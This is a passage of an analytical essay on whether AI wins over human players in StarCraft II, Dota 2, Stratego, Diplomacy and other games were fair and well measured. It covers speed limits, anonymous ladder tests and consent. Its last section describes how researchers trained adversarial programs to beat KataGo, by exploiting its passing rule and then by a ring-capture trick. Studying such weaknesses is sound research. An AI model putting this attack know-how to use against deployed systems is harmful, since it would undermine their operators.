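DeepMind and Churchill applied different standards. DeepMind judged AlphaStar against the ladder's top tier, and the ratings support its claim even after allowing for the small number of games. Churchill judged it against the very best players and by how it handled unfamiliar attacks. The ratings support Churchill's view on the first point, since they put all three agents slightly or well below TLO, who was not the best player in the world. The replays support the second point, but they show only that some unfamiliar attacks worked, not how reliably a prepared opponent could win.

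Two days after DeepMind announced the results, Blizzard let visitors play AlphaStar at its BlizzCon convention in California. *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* (Mamiit, 2019) describes the program as nearly impossible to beat, and *Take That, Humans!* (2019) describes players queuing up to lose. Neither gives scores. "Nearly impossible" may well have been true for most people in the queue, but it doesn't fit AlphaStar's record on the ladder, where it lost 29 of 90 games.

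Professionals also reportedly played AlphaStar there, including Serral, the 2018 world champion. Those games could have tested Churchill's claim about the very best players, but there seems to be no reliable record of the scores or conditions.

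## Were the matches against people fair comparisons?

Blizzard designed StarCraft II for players who look at one part of the map at a time and can give only a few orders a second. A program without those limits can beat a professional without planning any better. We therefore need to know how fast AlphaStar and OpenAI Five could act, what they could see, and which parts of each game the rules left out before we can tell how far AlphaStar's wins over TLO and MaNa, or OpenAI Five's over OG, were due to better judgement.

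### How control alone can win a battle

Suppose two armies of ten identical units meet. Each unit lands one hit per round and dies after taking ten. The first player aims all ten units at one enemy at a time, while the second player spreads shots evenly across the enemy army. The first player kills one unit per round, so the return fire falls from ten hits in the first round to one in the tenth. By the end of the tenth round, the second army has been destroyed without killing a single unit, because its 55 hits were spread five or six to each enemy.

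Both players built the same army and fought at the same moment, so planning had no part in the result. Real battles are less lopsided, because units have limited range and even weak players concentrate their fire to some extent. But choosing a new target every round requires the player to give new orders. A player who can give more accurate orders per second can win with a smaller army or after making worse decisions before the battle.

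How much of the map a program can see also affects whether a match is fair. Players often attack a person in two places at once, because the defender has to look away from one of them. This gains little against a program that sees the whole map. After losing to AlphaStar, MaNa told DeepMind that his style "relies on forcing mistakes and being able to exploit human reactions". Such plans can be excellent against people but achieve little against a program without human limits.

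### Average speed and DeepMind's January claim

Players usually measure speed in actions per minute, or APM. When DeepMind announced the December wins, it gave averages of 277 APM for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It also reported that AlphaStar reacted to what it observed in 350 milliseconds on average, and that a new agent with a camera was almost as strong as one without. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, faster reactions or its direct view of the game.

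Average actions per minute are poor evidence of whether AlphaStar had a speed advantage. TLO's average was much higher than MaNa's or AlphaStar's, yet he lost all five games. In a clarification five days later, DeepMind explained that his average was high partly because he used rapid-fire hotkeys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either human's.

DeepMind compared the camera agent with the wide-view agent in games against programs. Those games can't show how much a wide view helps against a person or how much click rate matters, so they don't settle whether the matches were fair either.

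### What the replays show

Korzekwa looked at when the bursts of fast play happened. AlphaStar was slower than MaNa in their second game. It averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) to his 270, and its peak over five seconds was 495 APM to his 615.

MaNa acted fastest early in the game, when he kept switching between selecting his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar acted fastest in the battle that probably decided the game. It kept its units together as they moved into MaNa's base, killed the most vulnerable defenders first, lifted others into the air with a special ability, and then attacked the workers.

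Korzekwa also tried adding useless actions to his own play against the game's built-in opponent. His average rose from 50 APM to 130, and he did about as well as before. He played only one game each way, but the result shows how easily APM can rise without any gain in skill.

To find out how fast people fight, he asked StarCraft players on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals and collected 51 tournament replays that included them. He used 15, leaving out replays that were too old to open or that repeated players, maps or pairings of races. For each player he recorded the three highest five-second peaks, checked the replay to see whether they came during combat, and added two to four more stretches of fighting. He examined the five games between AlphaStar and MaNa in a similar way.

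| Five-second speeds | APM |
|---|---|
| Professionals, frequent peaks outside combat | 550 to 600 |
| Professionals, typical peaks in combat | 200 to 350 |
| Most he could confidently credit to a professional in combat | 400 to 450 |
| Lowest combat peak by a winning professional | 215 |
| Lowest peak with which AlphaStar beat MaNa | Just under 500 |

In combat, AlphaStar exceeded 400 actions per minute (APM) in 14 five-second stretches, and 500 APM in six of them. A rate of 500 APM is about 42 actions in five seconds. Korzekwa found no wasted clicks by AlphaStar, and because the program did not use a mouse, it could not miss a target through poor mouse control.

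Human players' fastest stretches of combat were harder to interpret. Some professionals went above 450 actions per minute (APM), but their actions then included repeated clicks and orders to train new units. When Serral reached 600 APM for ten seconds, about a third of his actions came from holding down a key. Korzekwa reasonably left such bursts out of his estimate of human combat speed, but this makes the estimate a judgement rather than a direct measurement.

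He lists other weaknesses. He isn't an expert player, and he decided by eye what counted as combat. His software recorded events a few seconds off, which matters a great deal when the stretches last only five seconds. The sample was small, although choosing fast players should have made people look faster than usual. The software also left out camera movements. MaNa had to make many and the December agents made none, so the published averages understate how much MaNa was doing.

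These errors would have to be large to close the gap, since AlphaStar's peak speeds in combat were well above the typical human range. Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar's speed substantially influenced the match and was probably why it won, though he thinks this is harder to prove than many critics assumed. The replays show that AlphaStar had an advantage in the decisive fights, but not that a slower AlphaStar would have lost.

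### The limits DeepMind added

Vinyals and colleagues write that there is no accepted notion of fairness for matches between people and machines. For the 2019 games on the public ladder, DeepMind worked out new conditions with professional players and Blizzard. AlphaStar now had to use a camera and could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds.

The cap of 22 actions in five seconds equals 264 actions per minute (APM), which is within the range Korzekwa found for professionals in combat. At its burst of 495 APM against MaNa, AlphaStar would have taken about 41 actions in five seconds. AlphaStar's action counts aren't exactly comparable with a person's, however, because a single AlphaStar action specifies an order, the units to carry it out and the target, while a person may have to select the units first. Repeated orders also don't count toward the cap.

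The cap applies to the five-second total, so it doesn't prevent shorter bursts. AlphaStar could act as often as every 45 milliseconds, so it could use all 22 actions in about one second. In practice it usually waited longer between observations.

On the ladder, AlphaStar averaged 200 to 259 actions per minute (APM) depending on its race, and people averaged 234 to 317. AlphaStar's peaks for the three races ranged from 621 to 1,192 APM, and people's ranged from 890 to 4,199. Vinyals and colleagues cite AlphaStar's lower peaks as a sign that the limits were fair. But the highest human peaks probably come from held keys, which can register as 6,000 APM on some computers, so this comparison has much the same fault as the January averages. Their paper also plots effective actions, a count meant to leave out wasted ones, but it doesn't separate combat from the rest of the game. In the ladder replays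 Korzekwa looked at, AlphaStar's highest five-second peak was 380 APM, and it occurred outside combat.

AlphaStar also had two sources of delay. About 110 milliseconds passed between a frame and the action based on it. After each observation, AlphaStar also chose how long to wait before the next one, and this wait averaged 370 milliseconds. If something unexpected happens during a wait of length *W*, AlphaStar can't respond until the wait ends. For an event at a random moment, the average reaction time is therefore

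$$110 + \frac{E[W^2]}{2\,E[W]} \;\geq\; 110 + \frac{370}{2} = 295 \text{ ms}$$

AlphaStar's waits between observations varied and could last several seconds, so its true average reaction time was higher than a calculation that assumes equal waits would give. People take about 250 milliseconds to react to a simple visual signal in a laboratory, so AlphaStar had no general advantage in reacting to surprises. But it could respond in 110 milliseconds to an event that happened just before an observation, and it could choose to observe more often during a fight.

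### What the limits did to AlphaStar's strength

DeepMind measured the effect of the action cap by training agents under tighter and looser caps, in the same small Protoss set-up as its other ablations. Much tighter caps made the agents a lot weaker, but looser caps also made them weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that a faster agent may spend its training refining its control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies.

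Despite this result, speed may still have helped AlphaStar against MaNa. The experiment was short, and its test opponents were other agents, which, unlike a person, can answer a burst of exact orders with one of their own. It tested how training at a given speed affects what an agent learns, whereas the dispute about January was over how much speed helps a trained agent in a match.

A second test applied different caps, without retraining, to the agent that had only imitated people. The cap DeepMind chose made no difference to that agent's results against itself, which shows that it left enough room for human-like play. The test didn't measure how much the league-trained agents would have gained without the cap, and they had much more reason to learn fast combat.

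The camera also made agents weaker. DeepMind tested this with imitation agents playing the game's built-in Elite bot, so the drop in strength may differ for the final agents or against human opponents.

TLO's statement in the paper is the main evidence on how the limits felt to an opponent. He wrote that AlphaStar was very different from the January version, that the games felt "very fair", and that its control was precise but "certainly not on a level that a human couldn't theoretically achieve". He also noticed that it no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places, a human strategy that the camera limit had made viable again.

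TLO co-wrote the paper and had advised DeepMind on the limits he was assessing, so he was not an independent judge. His standard is also generous, because what a person could theoretically achieve may be more than any professional manages throughout a battle.

### The advantages AlphaStar kept

The final agents still received the game as a list of up to 512 units and buildings with their properties. Vinyals and colleagues describe several differences that remained:

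- AlphaStar could read facts that people must infer or remember, such as the armour upgrades of a visible enemy unit and the time until it could attack again. It could also detect units hidden behind others on the screen.
- It could select any group of its units anywhere on the map. People do this with hotkeys for groups they have set up in advance, which is less flexible.
- It could aim some orders at places outside the camera more accurately than a person can. Inside the camera it was less accurate than a person, because it chose from the same 256 × 256 grid of points everywhere.

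AlphaStar received only the owner, position and current visibility of enemy units outside the camera view. It could not place buildings outside that view.

Vinyals and colleagues say that AlphaStar didn't seem to exploit its extra abilities, because it had learned to play by imitating people. They cite TLO's statement, but it gives a general impression and doesn't examine these abilities one by one. Imitation probably did restrain AlphaStar's habits, since training penalised it for straying from human choices. But knowing exactly when an enemy can next attack could improve its timing without looking unusual to an opponent.

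### OpenAI Five's restricted game

DeepMind put most of its final limits on the program and did not change the rules of StarCraft II. OpenAI limited its program too, but it also changed the game, Dota 2. Vinyals and colleagues point out that OpenAI Five had no camera to move.

The largest change was the pool of 17 heroes instead of 117. Both teams chose from the same pool, but OpenAI Five had trained on these heroes, while the professionals had spent years learning a game with a hundred more. The professionals could not use any plan that depended on a missing hero.

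The small pool also made choosing heroes much easier for the program, because OpenAI could estimate the chance of winning for every possible match-up in advance. A pool of 117 heroes would allow about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> match-ups, over four billion times as many as a pool of 17, so the program would have needed another method.

Hero selection may have affected the match against OG. Berner and colleagues report that before the first game, OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning at 52.8%. OG's first choice of hero raised the estimate to 65.1%, and its next two choices raised it further. The estimates came from games in which copies of OpenAI Five played both sides, so they may be wrong about heroes that people use differently. If they were roughly right, OG was already behind when play began, after a kind of hero selection it had little reason to practise.

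Training slowed only slightly in OpenAI's experiment with 80 heroes, which suggests that a larger pool would not have been much harder to learn. But OpenAI tested all the agents in that experiment with only five heroes, so it didn't measure how well they played the additional ones.

The ban on items that let one player control several units could have hurt either side. A program that gives exact orders might have used the extra units better than any person. But people could have sent them to attack distant buildings without risking a hero, and the team that won ten games in the public trial did so by avoiding large fights and attacking buildings. That team's plan also included invisibility, which OpenAI had banned in June 2018.

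Hand-written rules made several decisions for OpenAI Five:

- They chose the order in which heroes bought items and improved their abilities.
- They decided which items each hero kept ready to use.
- They controlled the courier that delivers items.

In matches, OpenAI Five bought items from a fixed list for each hero. During training, OpenAI varied the lists at random, using statistics on what people buy. The fixed lists gave the program human knowledge it didn't have to learn, but kept it from changing its purchases to counter a particular opponent. The matches therefore provide little evidence about whether self-play can learn to choose items, which is a large part of Dota 2 strategy.

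OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers at each step, including recent changes in the health of visible units and their exact distance from its heroes. A person has to judge many distances by eye and click on units to see some of their details. Berner and colleagues did not believe this significantly biased the comparison with people, but they report no experiment that tested it, and people practise judging by eye whether a spell will reach its target. The program's aim was cruder, however, because it could only target a spot on the ground by choosing one of 81 points on a grid around a unit.

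The game ran at 30 frames per second, and OpenAI Five observed every fourth frame. An unexpected event could occur at any point between observations, and the game ran for another four frames while the network chose a response. Its reaction time was therefore five to eight frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. Berner and colleagues compare this with the laboratory figure of 250 milliseconds for people and note that people are probably slower during a real game. The average difference is small in a single exchange, but OpenAI Five's reaction time never increased when a fight became confusing.

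OpenAI Five could also coordinate more easily than a human team, a difference that gets less attention. Five copies of the same network controlled its heroes. They received nearly identical information, and part of the network passed some of it between them. Human players have to talk, and they may disagree about what to do. OpenAI Five was strongest in large group fights, and some of its advantage there may have come from this shared information rather than better tactics.

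### Six kinds of fairness

Canaan, Salge, Togelius and Nealen (2019) propose a more systematic way to compare such matches in *Leveling the Playing Field*. They divide fairness into six questions, which can be applied to AlphaStar and OpenAI Five as follows:

| Kind of fairness | Question | AlphaStar and OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Do both sides receive the same input? | Neither program had to read a screen |
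| Motoric | Do both sides act in the same way? | Neither used a mouse or keyboard |
| Historic | Have both sides trained for the same time? | Some December AlphaStar agents had played for up to 200 years of game time |
| Knowledge | Do both sides have the same access to facts about the game? | AlphaStar learned from human replays, and OpenAI Five had human-written purchase lists |
| Compute | Do both sides have the same computing power? | On the ladder, each AlphaStar agent ran on one consumer graphics card, which is hard to compare with a brain |
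| Common sense | Do both sides know the same things about the rest of the world? | People know what a wall or an ambush is before their first game |

No match between a person and a program of this kind could satisfy all six conditions, and it isn't clear that one should. An AlphaStar agent that had practised for only a hundred or so games, as TLO had with Protoss, would have been a beginner. Training time matters a great deal to a claim that a program learns as efficiently as a person, but hardly at all to a claim that the finished program plays at a professional level. The first two conditions matter most to a claim about judgement, because a program can use speed and sight in place of judgement during a game.

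The list also has no obvious place for OpenAI's restriction of the game to 17 heroes. Both teams had the same heroes, so the rule looks fair on perception and action. It was unfair because the program had trained in the restricted game, while its opponents had learned the full one. That is partly a difference in training history, but equal hours of practice wouldn't let the match test the strategies that the restriction removed.

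### Playing from a camera at human speed

A stricter test would make the program look at the same screen as its opponent. In 2016, before AlphaStar, AI Impacts asked researchers when a program that saw only a video of the screen would beat the best StarCraft players at least half the time. The median answer gave even odds of this by 2021. Programs after AlphaStar did not always come closer to this standard. Tencent's TStarBot-X, for example, had no camera to move.

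On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed a match under conditions of this kind in League of Legends, a five-a-side game similar to Dota 2. Grok 5, a planned model from Musk's company xAI, would play T1, the world champions, in 2026. According to GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI*, the program would watch the monitor through a camera, see no more than a person with 20/20 vision, and react and click no faster than a person. PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best esports* reports that Musk also said Grok 5 could play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting.

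The camera would remove most of the perceptual advantages that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had, because the program would have to read health bars and judge distances from an image. The rule on clicking is less clear, because "no faster than human" could refer to an average or a peak, and Korzekwa's replays show how different those are. Even a strict cap on both would let the program place every click perfectly.

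The published terms also don't mention coordination. If one model controlled all five characters, it would have the same coordination advantage over T1 that OpenAI Five had over human teams. The terms don't specify which characters would be allowed or how many practice games T1 would get against the program. If Grok 5 really learned the game from its instructions, the match would be a much harder test than the earlier ones, since AlphaStar and OpenAI Five trained for weeks or months on a single game.

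T1 accepted within days. At a press conference on 18 December, the team's star player, Faker, said he believed T1 could win (Outlook Respawn, *Faker confident that T1 can beat Musk's Grok 5 AI in 2026*). Grok 5 was expected in the first quarter of 2026 (Financial News, *Faker, Let's Compete*, 2025), but in late September 2026 *Forget GTA 6 (ahem)* (Allan, 2026) was still describing what Grok 4.7 could do. There seems to be no report that the match took place or that either side called it off.

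## What does anonymous online play measure?

The result of a match also depends on what the human player knows about the opponent. A player who knows that the opponent is a program that won't learn between games can spend a game probing it for odd behavior, while one who expects a human usually just tries to win. DeepMind hid AlphaStar's identity in its 2019 ladder games so that people would play as they normally do.

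### Why hide a program?

Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, the notice that told players about the test, explains that DeepMind wanted AlphaStar to face people's usual mix of strategies. If players had known which opponent was AlphaStar, some would have tried tricks they would never use on a person, and those tricks would have changed as news spread. David Silver told Scientific American that the team wanted the test "to be like a blind experiment".

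Battle.net's matchmaking also assigned the opponents, without input from DeepMind. They were strong players of all three races, each with their own habits.

A ladder rating also places the program on a scale built from games between people, without a long chain of comparisons between programs. This works only if rating gaps predict a program's results as well as they predict a person's. Vinyals and colleagues checked this by plotting how often the final AlphaStar agents won at each rating gap. The results stayed close to the curve that Blizzard's model predicts, as did those of people rated above 6,000. But with only 90 AlphaStar games, the check could have revealed only a large mismatch.

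### How players found AlphaStar

Blizzard asked for consent through a pop-up window in the game, and most players agreed. They could change their answer at any time. Blizzard told players that AlphaStar would play in Europe, that it would not learn from these games, and that wins and losses would count towards players' ratings as usual. Blizzard did not reveal the account names or when AlphaStar would play, and nobody could ask for a game against it.

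Battle.net had seven maps in rotation. Blizzard had changed the selection a few weeks before the test, and DeepMind limited the agents to the four maps kept from the old selection instead of retraining them. This did not reveal which accounts were AlphaStar's, because human players can also limit themselves to four maps.

At the 27-day stage, each of the three agents had one new account. Gong's *Where's AlphaStar?* describes how players on Reddit picked out three accounts they suspected were AlphaStar. All three had "barcode" names, made of capital I's and lower-case l's that look almost the same on screen. Many people use such names, but these accounts had also each played 60 games over a similar period, winning 53, 53 and 52 of them. They often greeted opponents with "gl hf" ("good luck, have fun").

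Replays gave players further evidence that an opponent was AlphaStar. They show the hotkey groups that people use to select units, and the suspected accounts' replays showed none. AlphaStar selects units through the game's programming interface, so it would have left this clue even if it had played more like a person.

Vinyals and colleagues write that the test lost its anonymity after 50 games. DeepMind stopped it at 60 games per agent, so at most the last ten games of each agent were affected, and many of the opponents in those games had probably not read the discussion.

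Stopping early was a bigger problem, because the ratings were still rising. The three accounts had won 88% of their games, whereas a player whose ladder rating has settled wins about half.

### What the repairs changed

DeepMind made three changes for the final test, after 44 days of training.

DeepMind spread the games over several accounts and switched between them regularly, which hid the agents better and let them play more games at once. It also kept opponents from knowing when they had met the same agent twice, so they had even less chance to learn from an earlier game.

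DeepMind also gave the accounts starting ratings, drawn at random from its estimates of the 27-day agents' strength. Otherwise, a strong agent would spend its first games beating much weaker players, and those games would provide little information about its strength. With these starting ratings, 30 games per agent were enough for a rough estimate.

The final agents won 68% of their games. By Blizzard's model, their average opponent was therefore rated about 5,800, roughly 260 points below them. AlphaStar often met professionals, but most of the evidence comes from games against weaker players, so the ratings predict results against the very best players less reliably.

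Because accounts started with random ratings, no single account's rating measured an agent's strength, so DeepMind calculated the ratings itself. The calculation assumes that the games are independent and that both sides play at a constant strength. A single rating would have misrepresented AlphaStar's strength if opponents had been learning to beat it, but switching accounts made such learning unlikely.

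### First games and later games

Let *w<sub>k</sub>* be a person's chance of winning their *k*-th game against the same agent, knowing it is the same agent. A hidden test like AlphaStar's estimates the average of *w*<sub>1</sub> across opponents, because hardly anyone plays the agent a second time and recognises it. More games make the estimate of *w*<sub>1</sub> more precise but provide no information about *w*<sub>10</sub>. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

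An anonymous test can also miss weaknesses that a person could find in a first game. If one opponent in a hundred uses an attack that always works, 30 games have only a 26% chance of including it. Even if the attack did occur, it would be recorded as one loss among several, and nobody would repeat it to see whether it worked again.

In OpenAI's Arena, by contrast, teams knew they were playing OpenAI Five and could try as many times as they liked. One team won ten games in a row. But the Arena could not show how OpenAI Five ranked among human players, because teams chose whether to play and were not matched by strength.

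An anonymous ladder test estimates where an agent would rank among people who play as usual, while an open trial in which people can play the agent repeatedly can reveal a reliable way to beat it.

### Four other systems that played people online

Developers have also tested other game-playing programs on public websites, including AlphaGo Master, a version of DeepMind's Go program, and Microsoft's Suphx, which plays Japanese mahjong. Others include DeepMind's DeepNash and Meta's Cicero. DeepNash plays Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of their 40 pieces. Cicero plays Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate alliances in private messages and then move at the same time.

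| System | Games | Result | What opponents knew | Chance to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Master, 2016–17 | About 60 | Won them all | Nothing official until afterwards | Small: fast games within a week |
| Suphx, 2019 | 5,760 | Long-run rank of 8.74, against 7.46 for top players | The site allowed programs in that room | Some: thousands of games in one room |
| DeepNash, 2022 | 50 | Won 42 | Nothing | Small: two weeks, and no sign that it was a fixed program |
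| Cicero, 2022 | 40 | More than twice the average score | The site took part in AI research, but not which games included a program | Small: repeat games, but an anonymous league |

**AlphaGo Master.** Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* reports that an account called Master appeared in late December 2016 and beat the world's best Go players, including the top-ranked Ke Jie. Other players suspected that Master was a program, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, confirmed it on 4 January 2017 in a statement quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google’s AlphaGo AI has been secretly dominating online Go players* (2017). He called the games unofficial and said that they used fast time controls, which give people little time to think.

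According to IBTimes UK, Ke Jie lost to Master three times that week, so at least one opponent had a chance to try something new. If the games were independent, Master's sixty straight wins would rule out, with 95% confidence, an average human chance of winning above about 5%. They don't show how often one player could win after long practice against a program that the player knew was fixed.

**Suphx.** Mahjong involves so much luck that a short test would have been useless. *Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020) reports that the program finished last in 18.7% of its games, compared with 20.5% for top human players. Avoiding last place is the key to a high rank on Tenhou, the website where Suphx played. Over 30 games, the standard error of a last-place rate would be about seven percentage points, several times the 1.8-point gap between Suphx and the top players.

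The choice of opponents limits this result. Tenhou admits programs to its expert room but reserves its phoenix room for strong human players, so Suphx never played in the room where the best people spend most of their time. The researchers compared its results with those from top players' occasional games in the expert room, which they pooled because no individual had played enough there. This is fairer than comparing ranks from two rooms with different scoring rules, but top players may not have tried as hard in the expert room.

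Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) report in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that DeepNash reached third place in both the 2022 and all-time rankings of Gravon, an online games site. They trained it to approach a Nash equilibrium and describe it as robust against opponents who try to exploit it. The Gravon games could hardly test that claim, because players there had no reason to look for weaknesses specific to DeepNash.

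Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues make this criticism and several others in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). By 2022 most players had left Gravon, and its final ranking for the year listed only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents did not know about the evaluation, so they may not have tried their hardest. They also did not know that its strategy was fixed, so they could not be sure that a trick that worked once was safe to repeat.

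These critics built a rival program, but some evidence supports them. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, where players knew what they were facing, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, a win rate of 68% compared with 84% on Gravon. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met. However, the championship players were stronger as well as better informed, and chance could explain much of the drop over so few games. The two results therefore do not show how much secrecy had helped DeepNash on Gravon.

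Meta reports that Cicero played 40 games against 82 people and sent an average of 130 messages per game. Each game had six other seats, so each person faced Cicero about three times on average. But the league was anonymous, so these players could not recognize Cicero from one game to the next.

Cicero's high score also doesn't show what it was good at, because a player can win at Diplomacy through sound tactics without being persuasive. League results cannot distinguish these skills, however many games they include. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes a follow-up study in which researchers ran two dozen more games between people and Cicero and annotated the messages to separate communication from tactics.

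### An open series against one expert

Sokota and colleagues tested their Stratego program, Ataraxos, in 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. They told him the program would not adapt to his play, and spread the games over three weeks so that he could prepare between them. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

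They also built a program for Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces per side. Niemeijer played 50 games against a version that chose its moves without searching ahead, winning 21 and losing 26. He then played 50 games against the full program, which picked its starting layouts the same way, so he already knew something about its habits. He won 14 and lost 31.

This is much better evidence that a system has no easily found weakness than 50 games on Gravon. A top player knew what he was facing, had a reason to look for flaws and had time to exploit them. But he was only one person, and players with other backgrounds might look for flaws elsewhere. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors at the 2025 World Championship. Those games add a variety of opponents, but the visitors didn't have much practice against it.

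### Ladder tests in 2025 and 2026

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two armies expand across a mostly hidden grid. For *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) kept one frozen agent on the game's public ladder for two months. The agent won 946 of its 1,147 rated games and led all ten weekly standings.

The agent used the same two accounts throughout, one of which was named L_7d_gae90_30k_ema, which reads like the label of a training run. Strong players met it repeatedly. Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, played it 256 times and won 67 games. A ladder can therefore also test repeated play if a program keeps its name and stays long enough.

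The totals don't show whether Mithraaaa's win rate rose with practice. A climb from 10% to 40% would have produced about the same overall result as a steady 26%, but would make the agent look much more exploitable. Straka and colleagues have released all the replays, so anyone can check.

Ratings earned against human players are also less stable than they seem. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) describes agents that played ranked battles on the site Pokémon Showdown for three months. During part of that time, a tournament required top players to open new accounts, which sharply lowered ratings among strong players. Many people also use several usernames, so an agent that beats 90% of usernames may not beat 90% of people.

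On some ladders, a rating also depends on how much someone plays. The rating shown on Generals.io starts low and rises as the site becomes more certain of a player's skill. Straka and colleagues therefore recalculated everyone's ratings from all 173,776 ranked games of the two months. Their agent came first under all six settings they tried, but in one, which counted only about the last ten of each player's games, there was a 25% chance that somebody else was at least as good.

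*Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) warns that a rating in Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an eight-player card game, reflects accumulated wins as much as strength. The researchers' program climbed from 6,000 to 14,007 over 392 games. It had trained against lineups built from human statistics, not through self-play. The researchers replaced it with newer versions during the climb, so the final rating does not measure any single version.

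They then compared the program's last 20 results on a public leaderboard with those of the ten highest-rated players. The program came first in 80% of them, against 59% for the top ten. But it was rated about 15,000 at the time, and the top ten may well have faced stronger opponents.

### Consent, disclosure and rating points

These tests differed in how permission was given. Each of AlphaStar's opponents had agreed that they might play against it. Gravon's owner allowed DeepNash to play, and Suphx played under a rule that admitted programs. Cicero's opponents had only the site's general notice about AI research. Ma and Wang played on their own account, with a person pressing the keys the program selected, and their ethics section does not mention telling opponents.

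The best argument against secret tests is that people should decide for themselves whether to take part in an experiment. A ranked game takes time and affects players' standing, and a site's owner can't agree to that for them. Telling players afterwards doesn't give them that choice. The objection is strongest for Cicero, whose opponents spent hours negotiating and deciding whom to trust without knowing that one of the players was a program.

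Opponents can also lose rating points unfairly. Suppose a ladder uses Elo with a step size of 32 and pairs a person with an account of equal rating. If the program behind that account wins 88% of the time, as AlphaStar did in its 27-day test, the person loses about 12 points per game on average. At the final test's 68%, the average loss is about 6. Battle.net uses its own rules, so the real figures will differ, but starting the accounts at ratings closer to their true strength made the test fairer to opponents as well as more precise. A player who loses a few points this way will tend to win them back, because their skill has not changed.

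The case for secrecy is that people who know which opponent is the program no longer play as usual, so the result no longer measures what the researchers wanted to know. Patients in a drug trial similarly agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. The games also have to affect players' ratings, because people may not try as hard otherwise. The burden on each person is small, and many people on a ladder already play strangers with anonymous names.

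This argument justifies hiding which games include a program, but not hiding the experiment itself. Blizzard announced the test and asked for consent, which most players gave. Asking for consent made the secret harder to keep, because the announcement set off the search that exposed the accounts. DeepMind could still finish the test by rotating accounts.

That solution would be hard to copy on a site as small as Gravon, which has only a few dozen ranked players. A strong newcomer who appeared just after an announcement would be obvious. Researchers could instead ask players months ahead to accept that some future opponents might be programs, though players might still become suspicious of every new account.

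Open tests largely avoid the conflict, because the player's knowledge about the opponent is part of what they measure. Sokota and colleagues obtained informed consent from all their participants. Telling Niemeijer that his opponent was a fixed program made the series a harder test of Ataraxos.

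## Did other self-play systems have hidden weaknesses?

Niemeijer could play Ataraxos a few dozen times, but a program trained to attack another program can play far more games than any person. The best evidence of the weaknesses such a program can find comes from Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is open-source, so researchers can run as many games against it as their computing budget allows.

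In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo learned the game by playing itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search then tries those moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

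### An adversary trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The training worked as follows:

1. The adversary's network started with random settings, which encouraged it to explore unusual strategies.
2. It played game after game against KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would not learn to imitate its opponent.
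3. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers let it query that network about any position, but not see the parameters inside.
4. It began against an early version of KataGo that did no search. Once it won often enough, it moved on to later versions, and then to more search.

Training the first adversary took only 20 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), about 0.1% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by exploiting how Go games end and are scored. A game ends when both players pass. Under the rules KataGo had trained with, an area doesn't count as a player's territory while enemy stones stand in it, even if those stones are certain to be captured. KataGo passed while it was behind on this count, and the adversary then passed too, ending the game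 and winning.

The researchers fixed this weakness by barring KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new adversary against the fixed version for 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. This adversary exposed a more serious weakness in how KataGo evaluates whether its stones are safe.

| KataGo's search | Adversary's win rate | Games |
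|---|---|---|
| None, repaired version | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits, repaired version | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 visits, original version | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits, original version | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits, original version | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps KataGo, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. The adversary used only 600 visits and did no better with more, so it was evidently not winning by looking further ahead.

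### A ring of stones

The second adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops only one move before the capture.

OpenAI Five, by contrast, predicted that it would lose the game in which the audience chose its heroes. A developer who looked only at KataGo's forecasts would have seen no sign of its weakness, and exploiters guided by such forecasts, like those in *For Honor*, would probably have missed it too.

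KataGo's creator, David Wu, gives a likely explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group of stones is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can never fill both. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real from the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more, the eye is normally false, but this rule of thumb fails for a group that loops back on itself. Wu thinks that KataGo's network learned similar shortcuts, which work for ordinary groups, and that looped groups were too rare in its training games to correct them.

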